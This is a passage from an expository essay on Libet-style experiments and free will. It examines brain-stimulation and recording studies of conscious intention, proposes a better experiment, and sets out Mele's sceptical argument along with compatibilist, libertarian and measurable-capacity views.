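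In separate blocks, the team left out one part of this sequence. To remove the intention, they had the stimulator close his hand at an arbitrary moment. To remove the movement, they kept the stimulator off, so he intended to squeeze but his hand stayed still, and the tone still sounded as usual. In other blocks they left out the tone, which did not reliably change the other reports.

| Condition | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
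|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | −597 ms | −526 ms |
| Intention and tone, no movement | −796 ms | None |
| Movement and tone, no intention | None | −355 ms |

Time zero is when the hand began to close, or would have if the stimulator had been on. The man reported his intention 199 ms earlier when his hand stayed still, and he reported the movement 171 ms later when he had not intended it. When both events occurred, their reported times seem to have shifted towards each other. The team calls this intention-action binding, by analogy with the binding between an action and the tone it causes.

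This bears on whether people infer W from the movement. If they only subtracted a typical gap from the time of the movement, the man should have had nothing to report when his hand did not move. He could have worked back from the tone, but that would not obviously make his reports 199 ms earlier. He more likely had some trace of the intention itself, and the movement, when there was one, shifted his estimate later. Lau and colleagues proposed a similar combination of cues to explain the effect of magnetic pulses after a movement.

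The team also compared his reports with the activity of his neurons. In trials without movement, the average firing rate began to rise 14 ms after the reported intention. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in this timing at about 120 ms, because the response remained robust when they randomly shifted the reported times by up to that amount. In 8 of the 66 neurons from the first session, the number of spikes before the movement varied with the reported time of the intention, and in one it varied with the reported time of the movement. At the usual threshold for significance, about three of the 66 would do so by chance in each comparison.

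Noel and colleagues contrast this close match with findings in the medial frontal cortex, where neurons change their firing 700 ms or more before W. But the match holds only for average firing. The decoder, which combined the signals from all the electrodes, distinguished intended from unintended movements 1,100 ms before the hand moved, well before the reported intention.

The man's clock reading is a bigger problem. On average he dated his movements 455 ms too early and the tones 512 ms too early, although he judged the interval between them fairly accurately (257 ms instead of 300 ms). The researchers suggest that his injury or his training with the implant may have changed his sense of time, or that the delay before each report may have distorted it. When the stimulator closed his hand at an arbitrary moment, he placed the movement 355 ms before it happened. He could not have felt it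 in advance, so he must have misread or misremembered the clock. If his reports of intention contained the same error, he became aware of intending to move about 340 ms after the average firing began to rise, a lag as long as Libet's. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for intentions, so the 14 ms figure is based on the time he reported, and the actual time of awareness remains unknown.

Noel and colleagues stress that they studied one highly practised patient, whose brain may have adapted in unusual ways, and that their neural results are correlational. Their experimental changes also do not isolate awareness, because removing the intention removed both the decision and the awareness of it.

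### Urges and intentions produced by electric current

Neurosurgeons sometimes pass a weak current through parts of a patient's brain before operating, to find out what those parts do. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) did this with 13 people with epilepsy, using electrodes on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres. They stimulated 299 sites for up to five seconds at a time while the patients named pictures. The current had some effect at 129 sites and made the patient move at 81.

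Electrical stimulation at 15 sites in four patients produced an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to occur. At six sites in three patients, it made them feel a movement that was not happening. These experiences usually came at the lowest currents that had any effect, and a stronger current at the same site often moved the body. *Functional Organization* links the urges to the supplementary motor area's role in intention. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* argues that the urge accompanies real preparation for the action, so it cannot be the delayed display of a decision made elsewhere that Wegner's theory implies.

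The details fit this reading less well. At one site, a patient felt an urge to move the right leg inwards, but a slightly stronger current turned the right shoulder. At other sites, a stronger current produced no movement. If the urge were an early stage of a particular movement, more current should have produced that movement. Even where the urge and the movement matched, the current could have activated two separate pathways, with the one for the urge responding to a weaker current. The patient would then feel the urge first, even though it didn't contribute to the movement.

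In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips or talk. Stronger currents convinced them that they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one patient who first felt a desire to lick his lips. After a stronger current, he believed he had spoken and asked what he had said.

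Stimulation of the premotor cortex, which lies in front of the primary motor cortex, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs and denied having moved them. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. Stronger currents produced larger movements, which patients still did not notice.

The parietal experiences also felt different from those in the 1991 study. Yong writes that the earlier patients felt compelled, whereas Desmurget's patients spoke of "will" and "wanting to" without prompting. But *Free will debates* points out that the researchers did not test whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. Someone may use the word "want" for both and still notice a difference.

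### What the double dissociation shows

In these patients, the feeling of intending to move occurred without movement, and movement occurred without awareness of it. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. It is good evidence that the brain activity behind the feeling is at least partly distinct from the activity that moves the muscles, which must be true for an experiment to change one without the other.

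Two processes that can occur separately can still be part of one causal chain. A car's engine can run while the wheels stand still, and the wheels can turn with the engine off if people push the car, but when someone drives it, the engine turns the wheels. The premotor movements show that a limb can move without a conscious intention, as it also does in a reflex, but they don't show what happens when someone moves deliberately.

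The parietal result seems to be stronger evidence against a causal chain from urge to movement, because the patients felt an urge to move and did not move. But people often let urges pass, and patients in the middle of brain surgery have good reason to keep still. They were also at rest, so if awareness contributes to a movement only once a decision is in progress, adding it would not reveal that contribution.

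Which brain areas produced the experiences is also uncertain. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* argues that the stronger parietal currents probably activated connected areas too. Desmurget's own explanation, reported in Discover, is that these currents reached areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold, and that the patients mistook the simulation for the movement.

Other experiments support the idea that people's sense of moving does not come only from the muscles. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020) reports on 12 patients who repeatedly manipulated a handle during brain surgery. Eight of them said "OK" while the movement went well and "stop" if they had difficulty. A current to the premotor cortex stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patients went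 on saying "OK". The other four answered just after the current ended, and all said they had performed the movement correctly. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating the brain's touch area instead, patients always noticed.

Fornia and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex compares the movement a person intends with the movement that takes place. This gives two other explanations for the unnoticed movements in the 2009 study. Either the patients had not intended to move, so there was no intention to compare with the movement, or the current disrupted the comparison. In both cases the patients were unaware of moving, which is different from being unaware of an intention. People are aware of both in an ordinary voluntary movement, but the argument from timing depends only on awareness of the intention.

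Researchers can also block or delay a movement that a person intends. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018) blocked hand movements by stimulating an upper part of the parietal cortex, and their patients knew that they could not move. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* recounts how Haggard and Magno delayed a hand movement in healthy people with a magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex, which had little effect on when participants thought they had moved. People's sense of when they move therefore seems to depend more on the brain's preparation than on the muscles, as Libet suggested. These experiments change what comes after the intention, so they can't show whether awareness of the intention has any effect.

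### Damage to the parietal cortex

If the parietal cortex helps to produce awareness of intentions, damage there should change W. Sirigu, Daprati and colleagues (2004), in *Altered awareness of voluntary action after damage to the parietal cortex*, gave Libet's task to five people with parietal damage, five with damage to the cerebellum and five healthy people. The parietal patients could say when they had started to move, but their W was later than the other groups'. The team proposed that the parietal cortex generates a prediction of the coming movement, and that this prediction makes people aware of moving.

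This result could distinguish a causal chain, in which awareness leads to movement, from a common cause of both. In a simple chain, damage that delays awareness would delay the movement equally, so the gap between them would stay the same. With a common cause, the damage could delay awareness without delaying the movement, so the gap would shrink. The later W in the parietal patients fits a common cause better. But the damage may have affected only how they remembered or reported the intention, and their awareness may have contributed to the movement in the normal way.

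The finding is also in doubt. According to Triggiani and colleagues, Lafargue and Duffau repeated the task in 2008 with three patients whose tumours had invaded the lower parietal cortex and 12 healthy people. The healthy group's average W was −191 ms, and the patients' W fell within the normal range. Both studies are too small to settle the matter. The tumours were also of a type that usually grows slowly, so other parts of the brain may have had time to take over.

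*Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* gives some support to Sirigu's team. It reports that W was later relative to M in people with this disorder, who have involuntary symptoms such as tremor, than in healthy people. The patients also had less activity than healthy people in part of the right lower parietal cortex when they attended to their intention rather than their movement. Across all participants, activity there varied with the interval between W and M. This links the region to reports of intention, but a correlation cannot show that lower activity there delays awareness.

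A late W also occurs in conditions other than parietal damage. In the studies that Triggiani and colleagues review, people with schizophrenia reported W at −19 ms and healthy people at −101 ms, while their times for the movement were similar. In another study, people with Parkinson's disease reported W at −249 ms and healthy people at −401 ms. People with either condition can still move voluntarily, but disorders this different could make W later in different ways. Several of them might make it harder to separate events that are close together in time, which would bring W closer to M even if awareness of the intention were normal.

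### Movements that people do not notice

People also make small movements without noticing them, even without an electrode or injury. In a 1990 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, Keller and Heckhausen had eight people count down from 3,521 in threes. The experimenters watched for spontaneous movements, such as a wrist bend or finger twitch, and recorded whether participants had been aware of them. In a second part, the participants did Libet's task.

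Readiness potentials (RPs) also preceded the unnoticed movements. They began about as long before movement as the RPs for deliberate movements, but they were smaller and lacked the usual peak over the supplementary motor area. In the Libet task, W, the time at which participants reported first feeling the urge to move, came 267 ms after the RP began.

People hardly ever decide to fidget, so an RP before a fidget is more evidence against premise 1, which takes the start of the RP as the time of a decision. A defender of Libet could reply that the fidgets involved unconscious decisions, but then the RP would be the only evidence of those decisions, and the two sides disagree about whether an RP indicates a decision.

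The experiment is weaker evidence about awareness. Participants who were busy counting may have briefly noticed a movement and then forgotten it. Even if they never noticed their fidgets, deliberate movements may still depend on awareness.

The two conditions also differed in attention, as well as awareness. Participants in the Libet task were watching for their own intentions, and in a 2004 brain-scanning study, Lau and co-authors found that attending to an intention increases activity in the pre-SMA, just in front of the supplementary motor area. The difference between the two RPs could therefore come from this attention rather than from awareness of the intention or its part in producing the movement.

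### Why these experiments do not isolate awareness

The table sets out whether the decision, awareness of the intention and the movement were present in each situation.

| Situation | Decision to move | Awareness of intending | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man, stimulator off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paralysed man, stimulator closes the hand unprompted | No | No | Yes |
| Current to the lower parietal cortex, patient at rest | Probably not | Yes | No |
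| Current to the premotor cortex, patient at rest | No | No | Yes |
| Current that stops a deliberate movement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unnoticed movements while counting | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Movements after parietal damage | Yes | Possibly late | Yes |

No one in these situations clearly decided to move without being aware of the decision. People who lacked awareness either made no decision or may not have made one. When an electrical current added awareness, there was probably no decision for that awareness to influence. The parietal patients come closest, but their damage was permanent and may have changed how they prepare movements as well as how they become aware of intentions. No one measured when they made their decisions, so we can't check whether the damage also affected that process.

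Stimulation that shifts W in healthy people has the same weakness. If a current over the motor cortex makes W earlier, it may have changed the preparation of the movement, the awareness of the intention or the later report.

### An experiment that would come closer

A better experiment would change awareness after a decision had begun. It would need a participant with electrodes that record the build-up to a movement in the frontal or motor cortex, and others over the lower parietal cortex, where a current can produce a feeling of intention. Noel and colleagues also recommend combining stimulation with recording, so that researchers can tell whether a current changes activity in a way that eventually leads to movement. The experiment could run as follows:

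1. The participant moves whenever they like. On each trial, a computer follows the build-up and marks the point at which it detects a decision.
2. On a random half of the trials, the computer then delivers a brief parietal current. On the others, it stimulates a nearby site that produces no feeling.
3. On a few trials, a tone interrupts the participant, who says whether they were intending to move. If the current brings awareness forward, they should say yes at earlier points than they otherwise would.
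4. On the uninterrupted trials, the researchers compare the delay from the marked point to the movement with and without the parietal current.
5. They repeat the comparison with a current slightly too weak to produce any feeling.

The current comes after the decision, so it can't change when the decision occurred, but it could still affect the later stages of preparation. Trials with the weaker current test for this. If the movement also shifts when the participant feels nothing, the current is probably affecting the motor system directly. If the movement shifts only when the current is strong enough to produce the feeling, awareness is more likely to be the cause.

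As in the earlier worked example, if the current made awareness occur 50 ms earlier, the movement would also occur 50 ms earlier in a causal chain, but its timing would not change under a common cause. If awareness is part of the decision process, the current should also disturb the recorded build-up.

The number of trials needed depends on how precisely the computer can time decisions. If it timed them perfectly, the delay from decision to movement would have a standard deviation of 80 ms, and researchers would need about 40 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 ms shift. A timing error of 100 ms would raise this to about 100. Without any marker of the decision, researchers could measure only the wait from the start of the trial, which can vary by about three seconds, and they would need more than 50,000 trials of each kind.

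The hardest step would be detecting the decision, because researchers disagree about which brain signal marks it. If people become committed only about 100 ms before the muscles become active, the current would have almost no time to take effect. Libet needed about half a second of direct brain stimulation to produce a feeling of touch, so a current that brief may not produce a feeling of intention.

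Researchers could instead try to prevent or delay awareness with a current that begins before the decision. The current could then affect the decision itself, so they would have to show from the recordings that the build-up was the same with and without it. Either version would depend on patients who happen to have electrodes in both places, because doctors position implants for clinical reasons.

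## What timing can show about free will

Even if an experiment proved that awareness plays no part in causing a movement, it would not show that people lack free will. That conclusion would also require showing that the result extends from laboratory movements to everything else people do, and that an action is not free if awareness plays no part in causing it.

Mele sets out the full argument in four steps. He defines an overt action as one that involves moving the body, such as signing a petition or pressing a button.

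1. Conscious decisions and intentions play no part in causing the overt actions that people perform in Libet-style experiments.
2. So they probably play no part in causing any overt action.
3. An overt action is free only if a conscious decision or intention to perform it is among its causes.
4. So probably no overt action is free.

The argument from timing is meant to establish step 1. Mele doubts that it succeeds, but he grants step 1 for the sake of argument and asks whether step 2 follows from it. He sets aside step 3, the theoretical premise.

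### From a wrist movement to other actions

Step 2 generalises from an unusual sample. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Brass and colleagues call this picking, which the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser contrasted with choosing in 1977. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical tins of soup is picking, while someone who buys a house is choosing, because they have a reason to prefer it to the other options.

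Mele suggests that people have automatic ways of breaking ties. Someone who is tempted to cheat on their taxes is not facing a tie, and may struggle with the temptation for days. Mele thinks this conscious struggle may make them more likely to decide consciously. He offers this only as a possibility, but anyone who relies on step 2 needs a reason to rule it out.

Philosophers also disagree about whether picking can be an exercise of free will. *Beyond Button Presses* (Waller, 2012) recounts an example from Robert Kane, who holds that free will depends on moments when people are torn. A businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting notices someone who needs help, and must either stop or go on. If only choices like hers are free, Libet's participants were not exercising free will, regardless of their brain activity. Other philosophers think people can also choose freely between options they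 are indifferent about, which would make the experiments relevant to at least some free actions.

Defenders of Libet can reply that arbitrary choices are the purest case of self-generated action. Someone who flees a fire is responding to the fire, but when nothing favours one moment over another, only the person can settle when to move. If conscious intentions do not start movements even then, it is hard to see when they would.

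This reply treats an action as more fully a person's own the less it depends on reasons. Many philosophers take the opposite view. Markus Schlosser argued in 2014 that the freedom to pick between indifferent options is real but insignificant, because free will concerns what people do for reasons. The reply does not fit ordinary usage either. In a survey Mele describes in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, 202 people read about a driver who presses the accelerator when a traffic light turns green, and 97 per cent agreed that she did so intentionally. Friederike Schüür and Patrick Haggard argued in 2011 that if neither outside events nor the person's own goals and preferences determine an arbitrary action, only a self that acts out of nowhere could start it, and nobody can say what that is or how to study it.

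The dispute about which actions matter would be much less important if the brain prepared all of them in the same way. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, by Uri Maoz and three co-authors, compared consequential choices with arbitrary ones. Participants repeatedly chose between two charities. In some blocks, their choice could decide which charity received a $1,000 donation. In others, both charities would receive the same amount whichever button they pressed, so the choice was arbitrary.

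The usual RP appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. Maoz and his colleagues explain this with a model in which noisy accumulation drives arbitrary choices, while deliberate choices depend mainly on how much the person values each option. If they are right, Libet's argument does not apply to deliberate choices like these, because there is no early RP to compare with awareness. Other brain activity could still come before awareness of a deliberate choice. A slow positive signal that builds up while people weigh options might also have cancelled some of the negative RP. Earlier studies cited in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) conflict with this result, as they found a larger RP before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones.

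Fong and colleagues compared free choices with forced ones. They write in Scientific American that neuroscientists had long assumed the two rely on different brain processes. The 49 participants collected balloons for an imaginary party. On free trials they saw a balloon in two colours and chose one, and on forced trials they had to take the only colour shown. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and named the colour afterwards, so the key press did not reveal their choice.

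The team looked at three signals:

- a positive voltage over the back of the head that builds up as people reach a decision
- the mu and beta rhythms over the motor cortex, which weaken as people get ready to move
- a readiness potential (RP) over the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand

The first two built up faster when people responded sooner, and reached about the same level just before every press, as an accumulator model predicts. The RP also reached a common level, but how fast it built up was less clearly related to response time. None of the three differed reliably between free and forced choices.

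Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than demonstrating a match. The free choices were also trivial, so the result reveals little about decisions with consequences. It does show that a gradual build-up before a movement is not a sign of a free decision, since the same build-up occurs when there is no choice to make. The team notes in SciTechDaily that two people can go through the same neural process and make the same choice for different reasons. If free will depends on acting for reasons, these signals may not show what matters about it.

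### Intentions formed well before the action

Many intentions concern actions days or months away. Mele gives the example of a man in his seventies with terminal cancer who talks to his family for a long time and then decides that he will end his life when its quality falls below a certain point. More is at stake in his decision than in a decision to flex a wrist, more conscious reasoning leads up to it, and he may not act on it for months.

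In a 2014 clock experiment, Mikkel Vinding and two co-authors had people form an intention and then either press at once (a proximal intention) or let the clock go round before pressing (a distal intention). The EEG before the two kinds of intention differed, which is a reason not to assume that findings about one apply to the other.

The best evidence that distal intentions affect what people do comes from psychology. Peter Gollwitzer studies implementation intentions, in which people specify when, where and how they will carry out a goal. In three studies that Mele reviews, some participants formed such a plan and others did not:

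| Goal | Did it with a specific plan | Did it without one |
|---|---|---|
| Examine one's breasts for lumps within a month (women who strongly intended to) | 100% | 53% |
| Exercise vigorously for 20 minutes within a week | 91% | 39% |
| Write a short CV by 5 p.m. (people withdrawing from drugs) | 80% | 0% |

Among people who made no plan, 39 per cent exercised if they had received information meant to motivate them, and 29 per cent exercised if they had not. Across 94 tests, plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals.

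These studies are closer to the interventionist ideal than Libet's, because the researchers changed whether people formed a plan and then looked at what they did. The women who planned a breast examination wrote down a time and place, and all 14 who strongly intended to do it reported keeping to the plan, with one possible exception. Mele thinks it would be "beyond amazing" if they had managed this without ever being conscious of their plans. In his view, consciously forming a plan makes a person more likely to remember it at the right moment.

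But writing down a plan makes an intention more specific as well as conscious, and people may feel more committed once they have told a researcher. The evidence that the women had kept to the plan came from their own reports. The studies therefore support the claim that conscious plans help cause actions, but they don't isolate what consciousness contributes. They still put step 2 in serious doubt. A person can consciously plan to exercise on Tuesday at six and then put on their running shoes without any conscious intention to do it at that moment, so step 1 could be true of every hand movement while conscious plans still shaped people's lives.

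Brass and colleagues argue that Libet's participants were carrying out a conscious plan of this kind, a conditional intention formed at the start, such as "When I say 'now!' to myself, I will flex my wrist." Psychologists call these prepared reflexes, because once a person adopts the rule, the condition can trigger the action by itself. The RP would then be part of a process the participant consciously set up, much as the preparation in N.S.'s neurons depended on her choosing to take part in a trial.

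### Predicting a choice several seconds ahead

In 2008, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, reported a much longer gap than Libet's. Participants lay in a brain scanner watching a stream of letters. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they became aware of deciding. The reported moment was about one second before the press. A classifier could predict their choice up to ten seconds ahead from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in part of the parietal cortex.

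The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the usual measure in information theory, this accuracy removes only about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about which of two equally likely buttons a person will press. Later studies replicated the result and extended it to choices between mental tasks, so the effect is probably real.

But the classifier may not have detected a coming decision. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska trained a classifier only on people's earlier responses, and it predicted their next choice about as well as the brain scans had. This is possible because people are poor at behaving randomly. If someone switches hands on 60 per cent of trials, always guessing the hand they did not use last time will be right 60 per cent of the time. Brain scans that contained a trace of the last press could allow the same prediction.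 The comparison does not prove that the scans contained nothing else, but researchers would have to show that brain activity improves on a forecast from earlier choices before calling it a sign of the next decision.

Mele thinks that Soon's team more probably detected a slight unconscious bias towards one button. Here two possibilities would produce the same accuracy:

- The choice is already fixed ten seconds ahead, but the scanner measures brain activity too crudely to read it correctly more than 60 per cent of the time.
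- The person is leaning slightly one way, as a weighted coin does, and settles on a button much later. Even a perfect measurement of the bias would then be right only 60 per cent of the time.

More precise recordings could show whether the early brain activity fixes a choice or only biases it, because the accuracy of predictions would keep rising towards 100 per cent in the first case and level off in the second. The modest accuracy is not evidence that the choice was already fixed or that it was still open. People can also have a bias that doesn't decide their choice. For example, a diner may lean towards pasta before opening the menu and still order the fish.

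In a more recent study, researchers predicted choices with something at stake. UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It’s Made* (2026) describes a video game in which players weighed rewards against risks. According to 刘 (2026), in *面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的*, a newspaper report on the study, the players were six patients who had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy or psychiatric illness. They had to decide quickly whether to enter or skip corridors containing treasure chests and bombs. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rose before they took a risk, while activity in a neighbouring part, about two centimetres away, rose before they avoided one.

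In easy cases, such as a corridor full of treasure, the "go" signal became dominant almost at once. In hard cases, the two signals alternated several times before the player acted. The researchers could predict the choice from this activity, but the alternation suggests that they were observing the brain activity involved in the player's deliberation, including its changes of direction. If so, the predictions succeeded because they tracked how the player was making up their mind. Their success is not evidence that weighing the risks had no effect on the choice, or that the outcome was settled while the signals were still alternating.

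### Whether a free action needs a conscious intention

According to step 3, free action requires a conscious decision or intention. "Conscious intention" can mean noticing an intention in oneself, as one notices hunger, or consciously making up one's mind to do something. A cook who makes up her mind to add salt is attending to the soup rather than observing her own intention, but she can answer at once if someone asks what she is doing.

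Richard Moran defended a similar account in 2001, arguing that people normally know their intentions by deciding what to do, not by looking inward for a mental event. Libet instructed participants to look inward. If Moran is right, the times they reported (W) may mark only when they noticed an intention, as Guggisberg and Mottaz also think, and conscious intending may have no definite start.

This makes step 3 more plausible, because it no longer implies that free people must monitor their own minds. It also makes step 1 harder to test with a clock, though other evidence should still bear on whether someone consciously intends an action. If the cook could not say what she was doing, or learned it only by watching her hands, we would have good reason to deny that she consciously intended it. Researchers who interrupt people before they move are already investigating a question of this kind.

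An action may not need a conscious intention at the moment of acting to be free. Waller mentions expert tennis players, who move into position for a particular shot without being aware that they intend to. Few people would call these movements unfree. Mele suggests asking a friend to flex a wrist several times during a conversation, and then asking how often they were aware of intending to flex at that moment. The friend may well say never. He thinks people in Libet's experiment may have had conscious intentions to flex mainly because they had to report them, and that unconscious intentions might also have worked.

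Responsibility for an action can also depend on earlier conscious choices. Mele notes that drunk drivers who lose control and kill someone seem responsible for the death, even though they did not freely lose control. Kane allows an action to be free if it has the right link to an earlier choice that formed the person's character. Under step 3, such links would have to count as conscious causes, and a timing experiment that covers only the last few seconds before a movement cannot detect them.

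In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Liad Mudrik and colleagues considered the wider question of whether free will is threatened by influences people are unaware of, which many experiments suggest bias their decisions. They concluded that such influences do not threaten free will in general but can limit a person's freedom in particular circumstances. This treats freedom as a matter of degree. An unnoticed bias towards the left button barely reduces a participant's freedom, whereas an unnoticed prejudice that regularly overrides an employer's own hiring standards makes the employer less free.

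Neil Levy attacked the premise more directly in *Libet's impossible demand* (2005). If an action is free only when the person consciously controls how the decision to perform it comes about, they would have to decide consciously to make that decision. That earlier decision would need conscious control too, and so on without end. No creature could meet this demand, whatever its brain was like, so an experiment showing that people fail to meet it is not evidence of anything specific to people.

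Levy's argument shows that we shouldn't require conscious decisions to have no unconscious causes. Libet's opponents can use it against anyone who treats brain activity before awareness as a threat to free will in itself. But step 3 can be read as requiring only that people be conscious of a decision when they make it, or that awareness have some effect before the movement. Timing evidence is relevant to whether people meet either requirement.

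Another version of the sceptical argument, which Mele sets out in his 2018 article, is that all the decisions in Libet-style studies are unconscious, so probably all decisions are, and a decision is free only if the person makes it consciously. Defenders of this version don't have to show that awareness has no effects, but they do have to explain why a short delay matters. Someone might spend an evening weighing a job offer, decide to accept it, and become aware of having decided 200 ms later. Mele points out that their conscious reasoning could still have played an important part in producing the decision. If it did, it is hard to see how the delay makes the decision unfree.

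### Three readings of the same data

Philosophers can accept the same recordings and still disagree about free will, because they disagree about what it is. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it. In *Readiness Potentials Do Not Cause Our Actions*, von Wachter (2019) counts Gomes and Schlosser as compatibilists. He notes that at least some compatibilists could accept Libet's claim that the readiness potential causes the movement. They would care about what kind of process the potential belongs to. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, hold people responsible for actions that come from their own capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Their example is a person who considers the arguments on both sides before giving 5 per cent of their salary to charity.

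By that standard, the game with the red light is as informative as any measurement of W. The red light gave participants a reason not to press, and they could still act on that reason for some time after the RP had begun, so the early RP was part of a process that responded to reasons. Compatibilists would have a bigger problem if a person's conscious reasoning never affected what they did, at least if they think the relevant capacity has to be conscious.

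In this debate, libertarians believe that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. Von Wachter defends a strong version of this view. He thinks that in a free action, at least part of the process that leads to the movement begins with an event that has no preceding cause, and that the agent brings this event about directly, in the light of reasons that do not cause it. If an RP had already set every action in motion, such an event could not occur.

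Von Wachter therefore asks what it would mean for the RP to cause a movement. If someone lights a pipe in a room full of gas, the gas is in a loose sense a cause of the explosion, but the process leading to the explosion begins only with the spark. Libet's argument requires the RP to be like the spark, with a process leading to the movement under way from its onset. Von Wachter thinks the RP is more like the gas, a state of readiness that leads to a movement only if something else happens.

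The evidence on stopping and on the accumulator model fits his description of the early RP. One of his arguments is less convincing. He reasons that if the RP starts the action, it should precede the movement by a constant interval, because causal processes of the same type always run at the same speed, as sound does in air. In one of Libet's participants, the interval ranged from 225 to 650 ms. But a variable interval is compatible with a causal process that began at the RP's onset. Fuses of different lengths take different times to burn, and activity that climbs to a threshold at different rates reaches it at different times.

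The rest of the evidence does not support an uncaused choice either. Even if a recording shows no commitment at −550 ms, the later commitment may still have had a cause. Some libertarians don't require an uncaused choice. They require only, for example, that deliberation be undetermined, or that an action's causes make it likely but not inevitable. As von Wachter says, they can accept an RP among the causes. The noise in the accumulator model does not particularly help them, because a random fluctuation that pushes activity over a threshold does not look like a choice made for a reason.

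Some sceptics about free will rely on Mele's four steps, so their argument depends on the experiments and on the generalisation holding. Others think that a free agent would have to be the ultimate source of their own actions, which nobody can be, because everyone's character and reasons have earlier causes. They take Levy's regress as proof that free will is impossible, not as an objection to their standard. For them, an RP before a movement is just one of countless prior causes, and they would reach the same conclusion even if awareness came a full second before any detectable brain activity.

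### Findings that would make a difference

Better timing experiments could still change the debate. The table lists four results that researchers might obtain and what each would bear on.

| Possible finding | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the intention always comes after the point of no return, including in choices made for reasons | Step 1, for the last decision before a movement, and the absence of a conscious veto | Whether earlier conscious plans and reasoning cause actions |
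| Awareness comes earlier, but is unrelated to the time of the movement once the time of the decision is fixed | A common cause of awareness and movement | Whether awareness affects which movement people make, or whether they move at all |
| A computer predicts serious choices in real time, almost without error, before people have finished deliberating | The view that the rest of the deliberation seldom changes the outcome | Whether the choice depends on the deliberation, and whether a predictable choice can be free |
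| Changing awareness shifts the movement while the decision stays the same | A causal chain, against step 1 | Whether the movement is free |

The second finding would be less damaging than it looks if researchers studied only completed movements. Awareness could give people a chance to cancel a movement without affecting the timing of the movements they don't cancel. The time of awareness could then be unrelated to the time of the movement on every recorded trial. To test this, researchers would have to include cancelled movements, as some already try to do by interrupting people with tones.

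Near-certain prediction sounds like the most threatening result, and it is the one people would disagree about most. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes free will, which he considers largely outside science, from a kind of freedom that science could investigate. A system has this freedom if no outside observer could reliably predict its behaviour, even by giving accurate odds, without destroying the system. He regards this freedom as necessary for free will. On his view, people would therefore lack free will if a machine could scan them harmlessly and give accurate odds for everything they did, even if it could never predict their choices with certainty. Soon's classifier was far from doing this, since an average accuracy of 60 per cent does not show that anyone can give accurate odds for each choice.

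Many compatibilists would reply that people are often predictable because of what they value. A teacher may be certain that a good pupil will solve an equation, but the pupil still has to work out the answer. Similarly, a machine could forecast a serious choice accurately because it had identified the considerations that the person would find persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants relevant new information after the forecast. If the information changed their choices, deliberation could still affect them at that point. If people ignored even decisive new reasons while believing that they were still making up their minds, there would be a much stronger case that the outcome had been fixed early.

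No result about timing could show whether determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The order of two events in the last second before a movement is compatible with determinism being true or false. For example, the accumulator model's simulated readiness potential depends on random noise. Computers usually generate such noise with a fixed rule that gives the same numbers from the same starting point, but truly random numbers would produce the same curve.

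Timing also could not settle whether determinism and free will are compatible. Incompatibilists worry that if determinism is true, people's actions follow from the laws of nature and events before they were born, neither of which is up to them. Moving the decision from −550 to −100 ms makes no difference to that worry. Anyone who finds it convincing has to look to physics for evidence about determinism, while anyone unconvinced has to explain why people can control their actions even when those actions have causes from before they were born.

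A recent proposal leaves timing out of the definition altogether. As Ruvid's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports, Paul Verschure, a psychobiologist at the Miguel Hernández University in Spain, believes that free will exists and comes in measurable degrees. He breaks it down into six capacities, which he illustrates with a person who finds a lost wallet while running late for work:

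- imagining what is not present, such as the owner discovering the loss
- acting from one's own needs and goals, such as getting to work on time
- generating alternatives, such as looking for the owner or going to the police
- working out what others expect and restraining oneself accordingly
- keeping to one's commitments and values over time
- experiencing the thoughts, decision and action as one's own

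Verschure also proposes tests of these capacities, for both artificial and living systems, that would examine the mechanisms behind behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Only the last capacity is close to what Libet asked his participants about, and someone could have the other five whether the RP came before or after W.

The fifth capacity also conflicts with the idea that predictability threatens freedom. If the person with the wallet has always been honest, anyone who knows them can predict that they will not keep the money, and Verschure counts this consistency towards their autonomy. The tests could measure how far a person or a machine has the six capacities. Whether having them amounts to free will is a conceptual question, like step 3. A libertarian such as von Wachter would say something is still missing.
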